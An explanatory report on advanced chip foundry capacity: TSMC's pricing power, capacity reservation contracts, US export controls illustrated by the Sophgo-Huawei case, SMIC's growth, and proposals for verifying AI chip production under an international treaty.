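Large buyers can influence the process too. Patel reported in 2021 that Apple helped TSMC define the basic process design kits for new nodes, which other designers then had to use. MediaTek had a leading role in developing the N6 and N4 variants and used them about six months before other customers. AMD designed its own libraries of circuit blocks for TSMC's processes. A competitor that arrives later may find the process better suited to someone else's chips.

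But these companies gained their influence by regularly buying advanced wafers and working closely with TSMC's engineers, rather than by paying for reserved capacity. They made few or no prepayments to TSMC. A newcomer who could afford a large deposit would not necessarily get the same treatment.

A customer can help develop a process without owning it. Under AMD's 2009 contract, the foundry owned the manufacturing technology it used, including processes it had developed specifically for AMD. If the foundry used one of those processes for another customer, it might owe AMD a rebate on the development costs.

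### What the foundry keeps

A foundry employs the people who know how to run the process, and it can compare yields, schedules and forecasts across all its customers, while each customer knows mainly about its own. AMD's auditors, for instance, had no right to see GlobalFoundries' contracts with anyone else.

The foundry can manage its capacity in ways that a customer cannot. Patel describes how TSMC made 5nm wafers early, during Apple's slow season, and stored them, which kept the machines busy and left more capacity free for later in the year. Apple could move its orders around, but TSMC arranged the production schedule that made this possible.

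A dissatisfied customer cannot leave quickly. AMD's contract allowed two years for a move, and C.C. Wei's estimates suggest that a new customer needs three to five years to learn an advanced process and reach volume production. A foundry can therefore raise prices for a customer already committed to its process with little risk of losing the current product.

TSMC seems to be raising prices while its capacity is short. TechNode reported in June 2026 that TSMC had raised its 3nm capacity to 160,000–175,000 wafers a month but still could not meet demand, and that it planned to charge up to 15% more for 3nm work in the second half of the year. *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) reports that TSMC plans to raise its base prices for advanced nodes by 5% to 10% for 2027. Customers that want more capacity for high-performance chips than they first requested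 would pay a further 10% to 15%.

That surcharge closely resembles Grossman and Hart's second print run. Suppose a customer has committed to buy 10,000 wafers, currently priced at $20,000 each, and needs 2,000 more. With the largest reported increases, the original wafers would cost $22,000 each and the extra ones $25,000. The customer would pay $270 million, 12.5% more than the $240 million it would have paid at the old price. Its commitment would protect it from the surcharge on the original 10,000 wafers, but it would avoid the rise in the base price only if its contract fixed that price.

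Higher prices alone do not prove that TSMC has more bargaining power. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei attributed them to the rising cost of materials, machines and overseas fabs, according to *TSMC, 내년 반도체 생산가격 최대 10% 올린다* (박, 2026). TSMC declined to discuss its pricing in detail but said that it reflected long-term strategy and value to customers, not short-term market conditions. Other foundries are raising prices too. TechSpot cites a TrendForce forecast of increases of 5% to 20% across the industry in 2027, with the sharpest for 8-inch wafers, which are smaller than those used in leading-edge fabs.

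The surcharge is harder to explain by costs than the general increase, because an extra wafer should cost TSMC about as much to make as a reserved one. The surcharge is therefore better evidence of bargaining power. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that supply-chain sources also noticed an "increasingly explicit assertion" of that power on TSMC's October earnings call.

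TSMC could probably charge much more than it does, given the shortage. Wei's restraint benefits customers, but those without a fixed price depend on him to continue it.

### How scarcity changes the answer

The same reservation can be a valuable right in one year and a heavy liability in another. If the price is fixed at P and the market price is M, then for each reserved wafer the customer needs,

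gain = M − P

and for each one it refuses, it loses the shortfall payment, s × P.

Suppose a customer has reserved 10,000 wafers a quarter at $20,000 each and must pay 80% of the price for every reserved wafer it doesn't take. If a shortage raises the market price to $25,000, the contract saves the customer $50 million a quarter. It may be worth far more if the customer could not otherwise get the wafers.

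In a glut, the market price falls to $15,000 per wafer and the customer needs only 6,000 wafers. It pays $5,000 above the market price for each, or $30 million in total, and owes another $64 million for the 4,000 contracted wafers it refuses. Without the contract, it would have been $94 million better off that quarter.

In 2012, AMD paid $320 million to get out of part of a purchase commitment, but in 2021 it was willing to pay in advance for guaranteed capacity on processes that were already several years old.

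A shortage helps a customer that has already signed a fixed-price contract, because the customer can hold the foundry to the deal. A customer that negotiates during the shortage is in a weaker position. It has to compete with every other buyer, and the foundry can demand prepayments, higher prices or a longer commitment.

In a glut, a customer has some leverage to renegotiate because the foundry wants its next order. AMD had little leverage in 2012 because its exclusivity agreement prevented it from threatening to move most of its processors to another foundry. For customers that expect to renegotiate in a downturn, exclusivity is therefore a greater risk than a large minimum purchase.

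### When reserving capacity may break competition law

Exclusive contracts can shut out competing foundries or competing chip designers. AMD's promise to buy from GlobalFoundries made it harder for other foundries to win AMD's business. A foundry's promise to reserve capacity for one chip designer makes it harder for other designers to get their chips made.

Neither kind of contract is automatically illegal. In *Tampa Electric v. Nashville Coal* (1961), the US Supreme Court upheld a power company's agreement to buy all the coal for a new plant from one supplier for twenty years, finding that the contract closed off less than 1% of the relevant market. American courts generally consider how much of the market an exclusive contract closes to competitors, how long it lasts and whether it has a legitimate business purpose.

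The result can depend heavily on how a court defines the market. Apple has reportedly reserved more than half of TSMC's 2nm output for 2026, but that is only about 4% of the wafers TSMC can process across all nodes. A designer that needs 2nm chips cannot use the older nodes, so the narrower market describes its situation better. Samsung and Intel might be alternatives for its next design, but probably not for one it has already finished for TSMC.

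A short contract can also hold back competitors when the product improves quickly. Nvidia's commitments mostly fall due within two and a half years, compared with twenty years in the coal case, but a competitor without supply for two years could miss an entire generation of AI chips.

Defenders of exclusivity usually argue that it makes an investment possible. ICLE argues that foundries and their customers depend on each other because both invest heavily in the relationship before they know what demand will be. It sees their long-term contracts as a way to share that risk. It also argues that high profits and market shares can be temporary rewards for innovation, since every new node gives rivals another chance to compete.

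As with Nvidia's suppliers, the argument about investment applies only to capacity that would not otherwise exist. ICLE's argument about rivals is weaker at the leading edge, where GlobalFoundries has dropped out and TSMC remains far ahead. Even if another foundry catches up at the next node, that will not help a chip designer that needs wafers now.

Regulators have looked at exclusivity in the chip industry. TSMC disclosed that the European Commission had asked it in September 2017 for information about alleged anti-competitive practices in chip sales. Reuters reported that GlobalFoundries had complained about TSMC's loyalty rebates and exclusivity clauses. At the time, GlobalFoundries was itself charging AMD for buying certain wafers from another foundry. In 2024, Bloomberg reported that US antitrust officials were examining whether Nvidia penalised buyers that did not use its chips exclusively.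 A case about hoarded capacity would differ from both inquiries because it would concern a buyer's treatment of its competitors rather than a supplier's treatment of its customers.

Anyone bringing such a case would need to show that the buyer reserved more than it could reasonably expect to use. In the earlier model, a customer earned $64,000 on each wafer it used and paid $6,400 to reserve an extra one. The fee is worth paying if the customer has at least a 10% chance of needing the wafer. If the chance is 5%, the expected profit before the fee is $3,200, so the reservation makes sense only if keeping the wafer from a competitor is worth at least another $3,200.

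A regulator could compare the buyer's reservations with the buyer's internal forecasts, but the results might be hard to interpret. In a fast-growing market, an honest but optimistic company could reserve just as much as one that wanted to keep capacity from its rivals.

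## How do governments restrict who can have advanced chips made?

Even if a customer has reserved capacity, a government can forbid the foundry to ship its chips. The United States uses this power more than any other country, mainly to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Its rules apply to TSMC's fabs in Taiwan because their equipment contains American technology, as TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei* explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, depends on foundries to find out what a customer's chip can do and who will receive it.

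### What a foundry knows about a customer's chip

A foundry makes its masks from the customer's layout files, so it knows the node and the area of the die. It also knows how many wafers the customer has ordered and where to send them. From the node and the area, it can estimate the number of transistors:

transistors ≈ density of the process × area of the die

If a process fits 100 million transistors in a square millimetre, a die of 300 mm² holds up to 30 billion.

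The American limits depend mainly on computing performance, which is harder to determine. One test multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the number of bits in each operation, and restricts chips that score 4,800 or more. A chip that does 375 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 3,000. Two of them in one package score 6,000, but the foundry that made them may never learn that another company packaged them together.

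BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes other gaps in what foundries know. A contract can forbid the foundry from analysing the customer's design file, and even a foundry that analyses it may struggle to work out the chip's performance. Chinese companies have also bought chips through intermediaries and shell companies, so the name and address on an order may not be the real customer's.

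In October 2023, BIS told foundries to treat an order as suspicious if the product had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, whatever the customer claimed about its performance. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its limits. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have a packaging company turn it into a restricted product.

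### The Sophgo case

In October 2024, TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and found components made by TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei four years earlier. TSMC notified the Commerce Department and said it had promptly reported a suspicious order for a chip that resembled Huawei's processor, according to Li in *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns*.

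The order came from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining machines. According to Reuters sources cited by TechSpot, Huawei had given its design to Sophgo, which passed it on to TSMC. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments to firm* reports that TSMC stopped its shipments to Sophgo, and that Sophgo then denied any direct business relationship with Huawei and sent TSMC a report meant to clear itself.

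By then Huawei had a large stock. US government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. TelecomLead puts the number at nearly 3 million. A year later, TechInsights found TSMC dies in several samples of Huawei's next processor, the 910C (Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips*, 2025).

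The order was still tiny by TSMC's standards. The research group Epoch AI says each 910C logic die is about 665 mm². If the 910B's die was the same size, about 80 would fit on a wafer. With the defect density in the earlier yield example, 74% would work, so 2–3 million good dies would take 34,000 to 51,000 wafers. TSMC shipped 12.9 million wafers in 2024 alone. An order of that size is easy to overlook among thousands of products, although TSMC could see how large the die was, and dies that large are unusual outside servers.

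The US government responded with new curbs on TSMC and, in January 2025, added Sophgo and several linked companies to the Entity List, according to South China Morning Post's *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor* (2025). Suppliers need a licence to send American goods or technology to companies on that list.

Reuters reported in April 2025, in an article carried by the South China Morning Post, that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The law allows fines of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions. If TSMC charged $10,000 a wafer, the order was worth $340–510 million and the maximum fine would be about $0.7–1 billion, which fits the lower end of the reported penalty. The Commerce Department had taken no official action at the time. It normally begins by sending a company a letter that lists the violations, calculates the fine and gives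 the company 30 days to respond, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*.

Companies have usually paid much less than the maximum penalty. In 2023, Seagate was fined $300 million, or 27% of the value of the $1.1 billion of disk drives it had sent to Huawei. In June 2026, Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for four years of unlicensed shipments of sensors and software to Huawei (Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei*, 2026). CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) finds that penalties are rising and that a pending bill could raise them further. Even a $1 billion penalty would equal only about two days of TSMC's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. Losing access to American machines and software would be far more serious.

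### The foundry due diligence rule

BIS published the foundry due diligence rule in January 2025, three months after TechInsights found the dies. Until then, a foundry could generally accept a customer's description of a chip unless something looked suspicious. A foundry or packaging company must now presume that any logic chip made at roughly 16nm or below is a restricted data centre chip, and so may need a licence to ship it. *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025), by the law firms ArentFox Schiff and WilmerHale, describes three ways to overcome the presumption.

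| Who vouches for the chip | What they must show |
|---|---|
| A designer that BIS has approved, or an "authorised" designer | That the chip is outside the restricted class, by the designer's own classification |
| The foundry, if it packages the chip itself outside China and other arms-embargoed countries | That the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors |
| A packaging company that BIS has approved | The same |

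For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

Because the limit applies to the finished package, a customer cannot avoid it by splitting a processor into two dies of 20 billion transistors each. The limit also covers smaller chips as processes improve. 30 billion transistors fill 300 mm² at a density of 100 million per square millimetre, but only 150 mm² at 200 million.

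The rule would probably have stopped Sophgo's order. A Chinese company cannot become an approved or authorised designer, so TSMC would have had to rely on the transistor count. A 665 mm² die has fewer than 30 billion transistors only if it averages fewer than 45 million per square millimetre, about half the density TSMC's 7nm process can reach. A shell company in another country would have faced the same limit unless it had become an approved or authorised designer.

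BIS began with 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom and Tesla, and 24 approved packaging companies, including Amkor, ASE and TSMC. To join either list, a company applies to a committee of US agencies, which considers its ownership, its record of complying with export controls and its ability to prevent diversion.

Authorised designers can get chips made more easily. To qualify, they must have their headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, have no Chinese parent company, and give the foundry information to report to BIS every quarter. The foundry names the designer and lists the restricted or presumed-restricted products it sold, with quantities. It also fills in a questionnaire about the customer. Warning signs include a freight forwarder as the final destination and a buyer who seems to be paying too much.

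These reports give BIS information about production that it previously lacked, but only for authorised designers. A foundry does not have to file them for an approved designer such as Nvidia, though BIS can require reports on an approved designer that causes concern. The rule also does not cover chips after a legitimate designer has sold them.

### What was in force in December 2026

The foundry rule's status was uncertain for more than a year. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips from the last days of the Biden administration. The foundry rule referred to that scheme, so the announcement raised doubts about whether BIS would enforce either rule, Alper reports. In August 2026, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, was still asking BIS to clarify that the foundry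 rule was in effect.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) originally gave authorised chip designers until April 13, 2026 to apply for approved status if they wanted to keep their privileges. *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to December 31. From then on, a designer can count as authorised only if it has applied, and only for 180 days.

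BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) ended the doubt when it took effect on November 19, 2026. It formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the foundry presumption and makes it harder to overcome. The change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorised and that are located, or have a parent company, in a country that needs a licence for AI chips. Those countries now include Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

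*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that the new rule also greatly narrows the route through approved packaging companies. BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from obtaining chips through shell companies in third countries. The article adds that Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging companies could lose business as a result.

The same rule requires a licence to supply AI chips to data centres that will rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS still claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, but it kept an exemption for shipments between private manufacturers during production. Without such an exemption, a foundry could need a licence to send restricted dies abroad for packaging. The rule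 is open for comment until January 19, 2027, so BIS may still change it.

The presumption already seems to be stopping ordinary products too. TSMC has reportedly paused shipments of 16nm and 14nm chips to Chinese designers until they prove the chips comply, which threatens the supply of chips for phones, televisions and cars (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*). Foundries can easily apply a rule based on node and transistor count, but such a rule treats many harmless chips as suspect until someone vouches for them.

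In June 2025, Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of companies that Taiwanese exporters may not supply without a government licence. TSMC would therefore need Taiwan's permission to supply either company even if the United States relaxed its own rules.

### Other powers over contracted capacity

Governments have several other ways to influence who gets a foundry's output, and the United States has used most of them at least once.

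| Power | Effect on a foundry and its customers | Use by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Can block a sale or attach conditions to it | Used often, including for AI chips to China |
| Priority orders under the Defense Production Act | Put defence orders ahead of commercial ones | Routine in defence contracting, but with no well-documented case of taking AI chip capacity from a commercial buyer |
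| Conditions on CHIPS Act grants | Limit where the recipient expands and when it is paid | Used in award agreements |
| US shareholding in Intel | Discourages a sale of the foundry business | The government has held shares since 2025 |
| First call for American buyers | Would put US customers ahead of some foreign ones | Dropped from the 2025 defence bill, though licence rules now contain a similar test |

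BIS's policy was usually to refuse licences to export advanced chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed this policy in January for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, and BIS now considers applications for those chips case by case. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or divert foundry capacity from similar or more advanced chips for users in the United States. It can ship at most half as many units of a product to China as it ships to American users. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips before export.

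The condition on foundry capacity would be easy to meet in a slump, but in 2026 TSMC's 5nm, 4nm and 3nm lines were full, so almost any wafer used for a Chinese order could have gone to someone else. An exporter could argue that it had reserved the wafers for this product and that no American buyer wanted them. The condition could therefore be a formality or close to a ban, depending on how strictly BIS reads it. A designer that commits to supply before it gets a licence bears the cost of a refusal, as Nvidia's H20 losses showed.

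**Priority orders.** Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the US government can require a company to accept certain national defence contracts and fill them before its other orders. The Defense Department uses this power routinely. A company is not liable for damages if complying makes it deliver late to a commercial customer, so even a customer with a binding capacity guarantee could lose its place and have no claim against the foundry.

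The act binds companies in the United States, so it could move an order to the front of the queue at TSMC's Arizona fabs or Intel's, but not in Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of its advanced wafers. It also cannot make wafer production much faster than physics and the process allow, or make a design for TSMC's process work on Intel's. The government would get AI chips sooner by taking finished accelerators from a distributor's or cloud company's orders than by starting new wafers.

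Under Intel's *Direct Funding Agreement* (2024) for its CHIPS Act grant, the Commerce Department would pay for projects in four states only after Intel reached specified milestones. If a project earned more than an agreed amount, Intel would have to share the surplus, up to 75% of the grant for that project. The agreement also covers changes of control and the return of grant money. The CHIPS Act itself bars recipients from significantly expanding advanced chipmaking in China for ten years.

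These terms cover Intel's investment and ownership, so a foundry can meet them while selling all its wafers to one customer or turning away a company the government wants it to serve.

In August 2025, the US government agreed to take about 10% of Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion in grants that it had awarded but not yet paid. As part of the deal, it gave up its contractual rights to recover the money Intel had already received or to share in the profits from it.

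The shares came without a board seat, and the government agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. It also received the right to buy another 5% of Intel at a fixed price if Intel owned less than 51% of its foundry business, which makes selling the fabs more expensive for Intel. Like any other shareholder, the government needs a supply contract if it wants wafers.

The GAIN AI Act, proposed in 2025, would have required companies to offer advanced AI chips to American customers before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate put it in that year's defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final law. Nvidia opposed the act, saying the company never deprived American customers to serve others. This became harder to argue in 2026, when Nvidia told investors that limited supply was holding back its sales.

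During a shortage, a right of first refusal works much like an export ban, because American buyers would take everything on offer. But it would apply to finished chips, so it would not help a small American designer that could not get wafers. The January 2026 licence policy has much the same aim, but BIS can change it more easily than Congress can change a law.

### What dedicated capacity does to screening

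A line that serves one customer is easier to check than one that serves hundreds. The foundry knows whose masks belong there, so an unfamiliar design would stand out. It can also investigate the customer in depth before building the line. Sophgo could hardly have escaped notice as a fab's only customer, rather than as one of TSMC's 500 or so.

However, the customer named in the contract may not be the only user. GlobalFoundries' line for GM makes chips for GM's suppliers. Adaptec could resell its unused capacity if TSMC found the buyer acceptable. Broadcom, an approved designer, orders chips that its clients have specified, including OpenAI, which was not on BIS's original list. A foundry that screens only the company that signed the contract would miss these users.

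Dependence on one customer can also make a foundry less willing to investigate that customer. TSMC could drop Sophgo and lose well under 1% of its output. The $28 billion fab in the earlier example earned $9.6 billion a year before depreciation when full. If it had a single customer, the foundry would risk all of that by stopping shipments, and might find few other buyers ready to use the capacity. BIS reduces this conflict of interest when it approves designers itself, but it still relies on the foundry to report anything suspicious later.

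If the customer owns and runs the fab, nobody at the factory is independent of the customer. BIS describes the companies covered by its foundry rule as manufacturers of chips designed by another party. A company that makes only its own designs has no outside customer to investigate. Export rules would still apply when it shipped chips abroad, but the government would depend on the company's own account of what it made. If SpaceX and Tesla ran Terafab themselves, further checks could be lost, because they also plan to make memory and package chips there. If TSMC operated Terafab, as it has demanded, a separate company would still see every wafer.

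A fab of this kind may also be able to refuse priority orders. Commerce Department regulations generally let a company refuse such an order for an item that it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. The department can still specifically direct the company to accept the order, but an ordinary foundry has to accept it without such a directive.

The independent check did little to prevent the violation in the Sophgo case. TSMC made at least 2 million dies before anyone raised the alarm in public, and TechInsights found the evidence in a finished product. But once TSMC had the evidence, it had good reason to cut off a small customer and report to the US government, whereas a fab owned by Huawei would have continued production. The 2025 rule is meant to make the check work earlier by replacing the foundry's judgement with a number it can verify.

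### Huawei and SMIC

American rules depend on foundries fearing American penalties. SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, has been on the Entity List since 2020, and BIS now generally refuses licences to supply it, but decides case by case on items used to make older 200 mm wafers (Holland & Knight, 2024). The rules also forbid SMIC to use American technology to make chips for Huawei, but this is hard to enforce because BIS cannot inspect SMIC's fabs and SMIC already faces most of the penalties that would deter TSMC.

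Huawei has been moving its production to SMIC. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 processor, the Ascend 950, to depend much more heavily on SMIC than the 910C did. The 950 also uses smaller dies, two of about 400 mm² compared with the 910C's two of about 665 mm². Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably made them smaller to improve yield.

The yield formula shows how much smaller dies could help. Suppose SMIC's process leaves 0.3 defects per square centimetre, several times as many as in the earlier example. About 14% of the larger dies would work, or 11 of the 80 on a wafer, compared with about 30% of the smaller ones, or 43 of roughly 143. At two dies per processor, a wafer would supply 21 processors instead of 5, though each would have less silicon.

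SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called those figures conservative. If all 60,000 wafers a month went to Huawei's 950, SMIC would produce about 31 million good dies a year at the assumed yield. SemiAnalysis also estimates tens of millions. SMIC makes other chips at these nodes, so the real number is certainly lower. But even with a tenth of that capacity, Huawei would get about 3 million dies a year, roughly as many as it obtained from TSMC through Sophgo.

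Memory may be a tighter limit. TechInsights found older high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in Huawei's 910C, and the United States restricted exports of this type of memory to China in December 2024. Huawei can use its own memory in the 950, but the number of processors it can finish depends on how quickly China learns to make enough high-bandwidth memory.

The restrictions have both hurt and helped SMIC. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, argues that US sanctions have given it a captive market for AI chips. If TSMC's pause on 16nm and 14nm shipments lasts, more Chinese designers will have to turn to SMIC for wafers. Their orders would give SMIC more money to expand, but in the short run, phone and car chips might compete with Huawei's processors for some of the same machines.

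Huawei is also building its own fabs and working with SMIC on process technology, according to SemiAnalysis, and export controls do not cover all of these fabs. The Entity List restricts companies by name, so a new company can buy equipment until a government connects it to Huawei. Once the fabs are running, Huawei will be the designer, manufacturer and customer, so no outside foundry will be able to refuse its orders. BIS will learn about its output mainly from intelligence, suppliers and teardowns.

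The United States and its allies can still control the supply of machines, spare parts and maintenance. China has no access to ASML's EUV machines, so SMIC has to print its finest layers in several exposures with older equipment, which uses more machine time and lowers yields. Some of that older equipment still comes from the Netherlands. In April 2026, Moolenaar urged the US government to control Dutch shipments to advanced Chinese fabs even if the Dutch government did not act, and warned that the exports would be much harder to reverse once the first machines had arrived.

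## How could AI chip production be monitored under an international agreement?

Export controls can stop a foundry from shipping a chip, but they don't give the United States a count of the AI chips being made in China. If the two countries agreed to limit advanced AI, each would want such a count from the other, and researchers have worked out in some detail how inspectors might produce one. Many of these proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt development of AI smarter than humans. Its papers support one another, but several share authors, so their agreement is weak evidence that the plans would work.

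### Why the proposals start with fabs

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI survey by Scher and Thiergart (2024), reports that fewer than 20 facilities make cutting-edge AI chips. There are tens of thousands of data centres, and it is hard to tell from outside which ones hold AI chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the survey therefore recommends tracking the chips, starting in the supply chain, over searching for the data centres that hold them.

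A new fab is also hard to hide, because building one takes thousands of people and running it takes a lot of electricity. Photographs showed Terafab's foundations about two years before its planned start of volume production. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives the detection of new fabs its highest rating for technological readiness.

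Inspectors could also track chipmaking machines. ASML makes every EUV machine, so inspectors could compare its delivery records with the machines they find. But SMIC makes AI processors without EUV, so a treaty that tracked only EUV machines would miss China's own AI chips. Older machines are much more widespread. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China remains the largest market for chipmaking equipment and that poor checks after sale let Chinese fabs maintain restricted machines.

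### What the proposals would require

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Six would track chip production, three would inspect fabs and two would cap output.

Scher and Thiergart's survey rates the feasibility of each measure and estimates how long it would take to design and introduce.

| Measure | Feasibility | Time needed |
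|---|---|---|
| Register of production facilities | High | Under 1 year |
| Inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs | High | Under 1 year |
| Intelligence gathering on unregistered fabs | High | Under 1 year |
| Shared export controls | High | Under 2 years |
| Chain of custody for chips and components | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Tracking of raw materials and machines | Medium | 1–3 years |

"High" means Scher and Thiergart know of no major technological hurdle. "Medium" means the measure needs some new technology, which fewer than 200 experts could probably develop in a year. For these ratings, they assume that governments everywhere want an agreement as badly as the United States wanted to respond to the September 11, 2001, attacks. They call their assumptions "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of the estimates.

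Inspecting a fab looks easier than keeping paperwork because the survey assumes inspectors will have permission, which is most of what they need. A chain of custody requires many companies to keep compatible records. Barnett and colleagues, who include one of the survey's authors, rate fab inspection only "medium" because putting it into practice would take significant effort. Their rating better reflects what a treaty body would face.

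Under shared export controls, the members of an agreement would use one list of countries that need a licence from an international authority to buy AI chips or major components. According to the survey, such controls would be hard to maintain if a member later decided to break them.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a complete draft treaty. It would ban using more than 10^24 calculations to train an AI model, a limit slightly below what developers used for models near the state of the art in 2025. Under Article VI, inspectors would follow each AI chip from the fabrication of its processor and memory, through testing, packaging and assembly, to installation in a declared data centre. If they could not track production at a fab, the fab would have to stop making AI chips until they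 could.

Members could normally sell chips to one another, but any transfer of chipmaking machines would need a consensus of the treaty's executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Under that wording, China could stop ASML from delivering a machine to TSMC in Arizona, and the United States could stop a delivery to SMIC. The proposed rules are stricter for machines because a country could join, build up its fabs and then withdraw. Sales of either chips or machines to countries outside the agreement would normally be refused.

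The council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year, leaving enough to replace ageing chips and expand modestly. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If a chip lasts five years, replacing them takes about 4 million a year. One line that processes 20,000 wafers a month, at 21 accelerators a wafer, would make about 5 million a year. A cap near the replacement rate would therefore leave many lines that customers have reserved for AI chips without AI work. The contracts for those lines would need to specify who pays, and under a force majeure clause like Adaptec's, the customer and the manufacturer might dispute a prepayment.

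In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) considered ways a fab's owner might cheat and matched each with checks, most of which have close equivalents in nuclear arms control.

| Way to cheat | Ways to detect it |
|---|---|
| Report less output than the fab makes | Instruments on the machines or their power supply; records of materials bought; checks on everything leaving the site |
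| Run hidden machines in a declared fab | Inspections; comparison of the building with its declared layout; suppliers' sales records |
| Build a secret fab | Satellites and other intelligence; suppliers' sales records; short-notice "challenge" inspections |
| Divert chips in storage or transit | Random checks of serial numbers; video surveillance |
| Pretend to destroy old chips or machines | Inspectors or cameras at the destruction site |

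Baker looked at three kinds of nuclear agreement and found that the strongest system for each had no known major failure. Earlier, weaker systems did fail. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used to concentrate on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite IAEA inspections.

The comparison is less helpful because chips are much smaller than missiles. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors at a factory gate only had to examine vehicles big enough to carry a missile. One person can lift a standard sealed carrier of 25 wafers, which holds the processors for 525 accelerators, assuming the same 21 accelerators per wafer, so gate checks at a fab would have to be far more intrusive.

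### Following a chip from wafer to data centre

These proposals fit together into a system with five stages.

First, the owner declares each fab and its layout, machines and capacity, and inspectors check for hidden rooms and machines. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests using the floor area or the number of lithography machines to calculate the most a fab could produce. Suppose a fab declares 20,000 wafers a month with 20 EUV exposures each, and a machine can do 72,000 exposures a month. The fab needs six machines, but six could process 21,600 wafers. The extra 1,600 wafers would supply 33,600 accelerators, at 21 per wafer, so counting machines can expose only large false declarations.

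A treaty also has to define which chips it covers, because a production line that makes AI processors can make phone chips too. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could recognise today's AI chips by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. They expect designs to change, so they leave the definition to an annex. A designer trying to evade the treaty could start by changing the memory. A cruder solution, used in the American foundry rule, is to presume that any dense, advanced chip is an AI chip until someone shows otherwise. That would be harder to evade but would subject many ordinary chips to inspection.

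Second, inspectors count the wafers going in. They compare deliveries from makers of blank wafers with the fab's records and with readings from instruments on the machines. Fabs also process test wafers that never become products. The accounts need a separate entry for these, or the owner could pass off a hidden batch of production wafers as tests.

Third, they account for every die. The number of dies on the finished wafers must equal the total of those that passed testing, those that failed and those lost on broken wafers. Inspectors should keep the failed dies under seal until they have watched them being destroyed. The draft treaty similarly treats defective AI chips as working until the treaty body has certified that they no longer exist.

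Trade secrets become a serious problem at this stage. Inspectors do not need the recipe for each machine, but anyone who knows how many dies passed and failed can calculate the yield, which competitors would want to know. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors just enough access to check compliance, but in a fab that still has to include the yield. Private contracts such as AMD's with GlobalFoundries use independent auditors for a similar reason, and an inspector could report only whether the totals matched. The foundry would still have to trust the inspector, which would be difficult if the inspector worked for a government that was financing a competitor.

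Fourth, the packaging company records the processors and memory stacks it receives and gives each finished accelerator a unique identifier. A secret key stored in the chip is harder to fake than a printed serial number, which is easy to copy. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a secure identifier would take one to three years to introduce.

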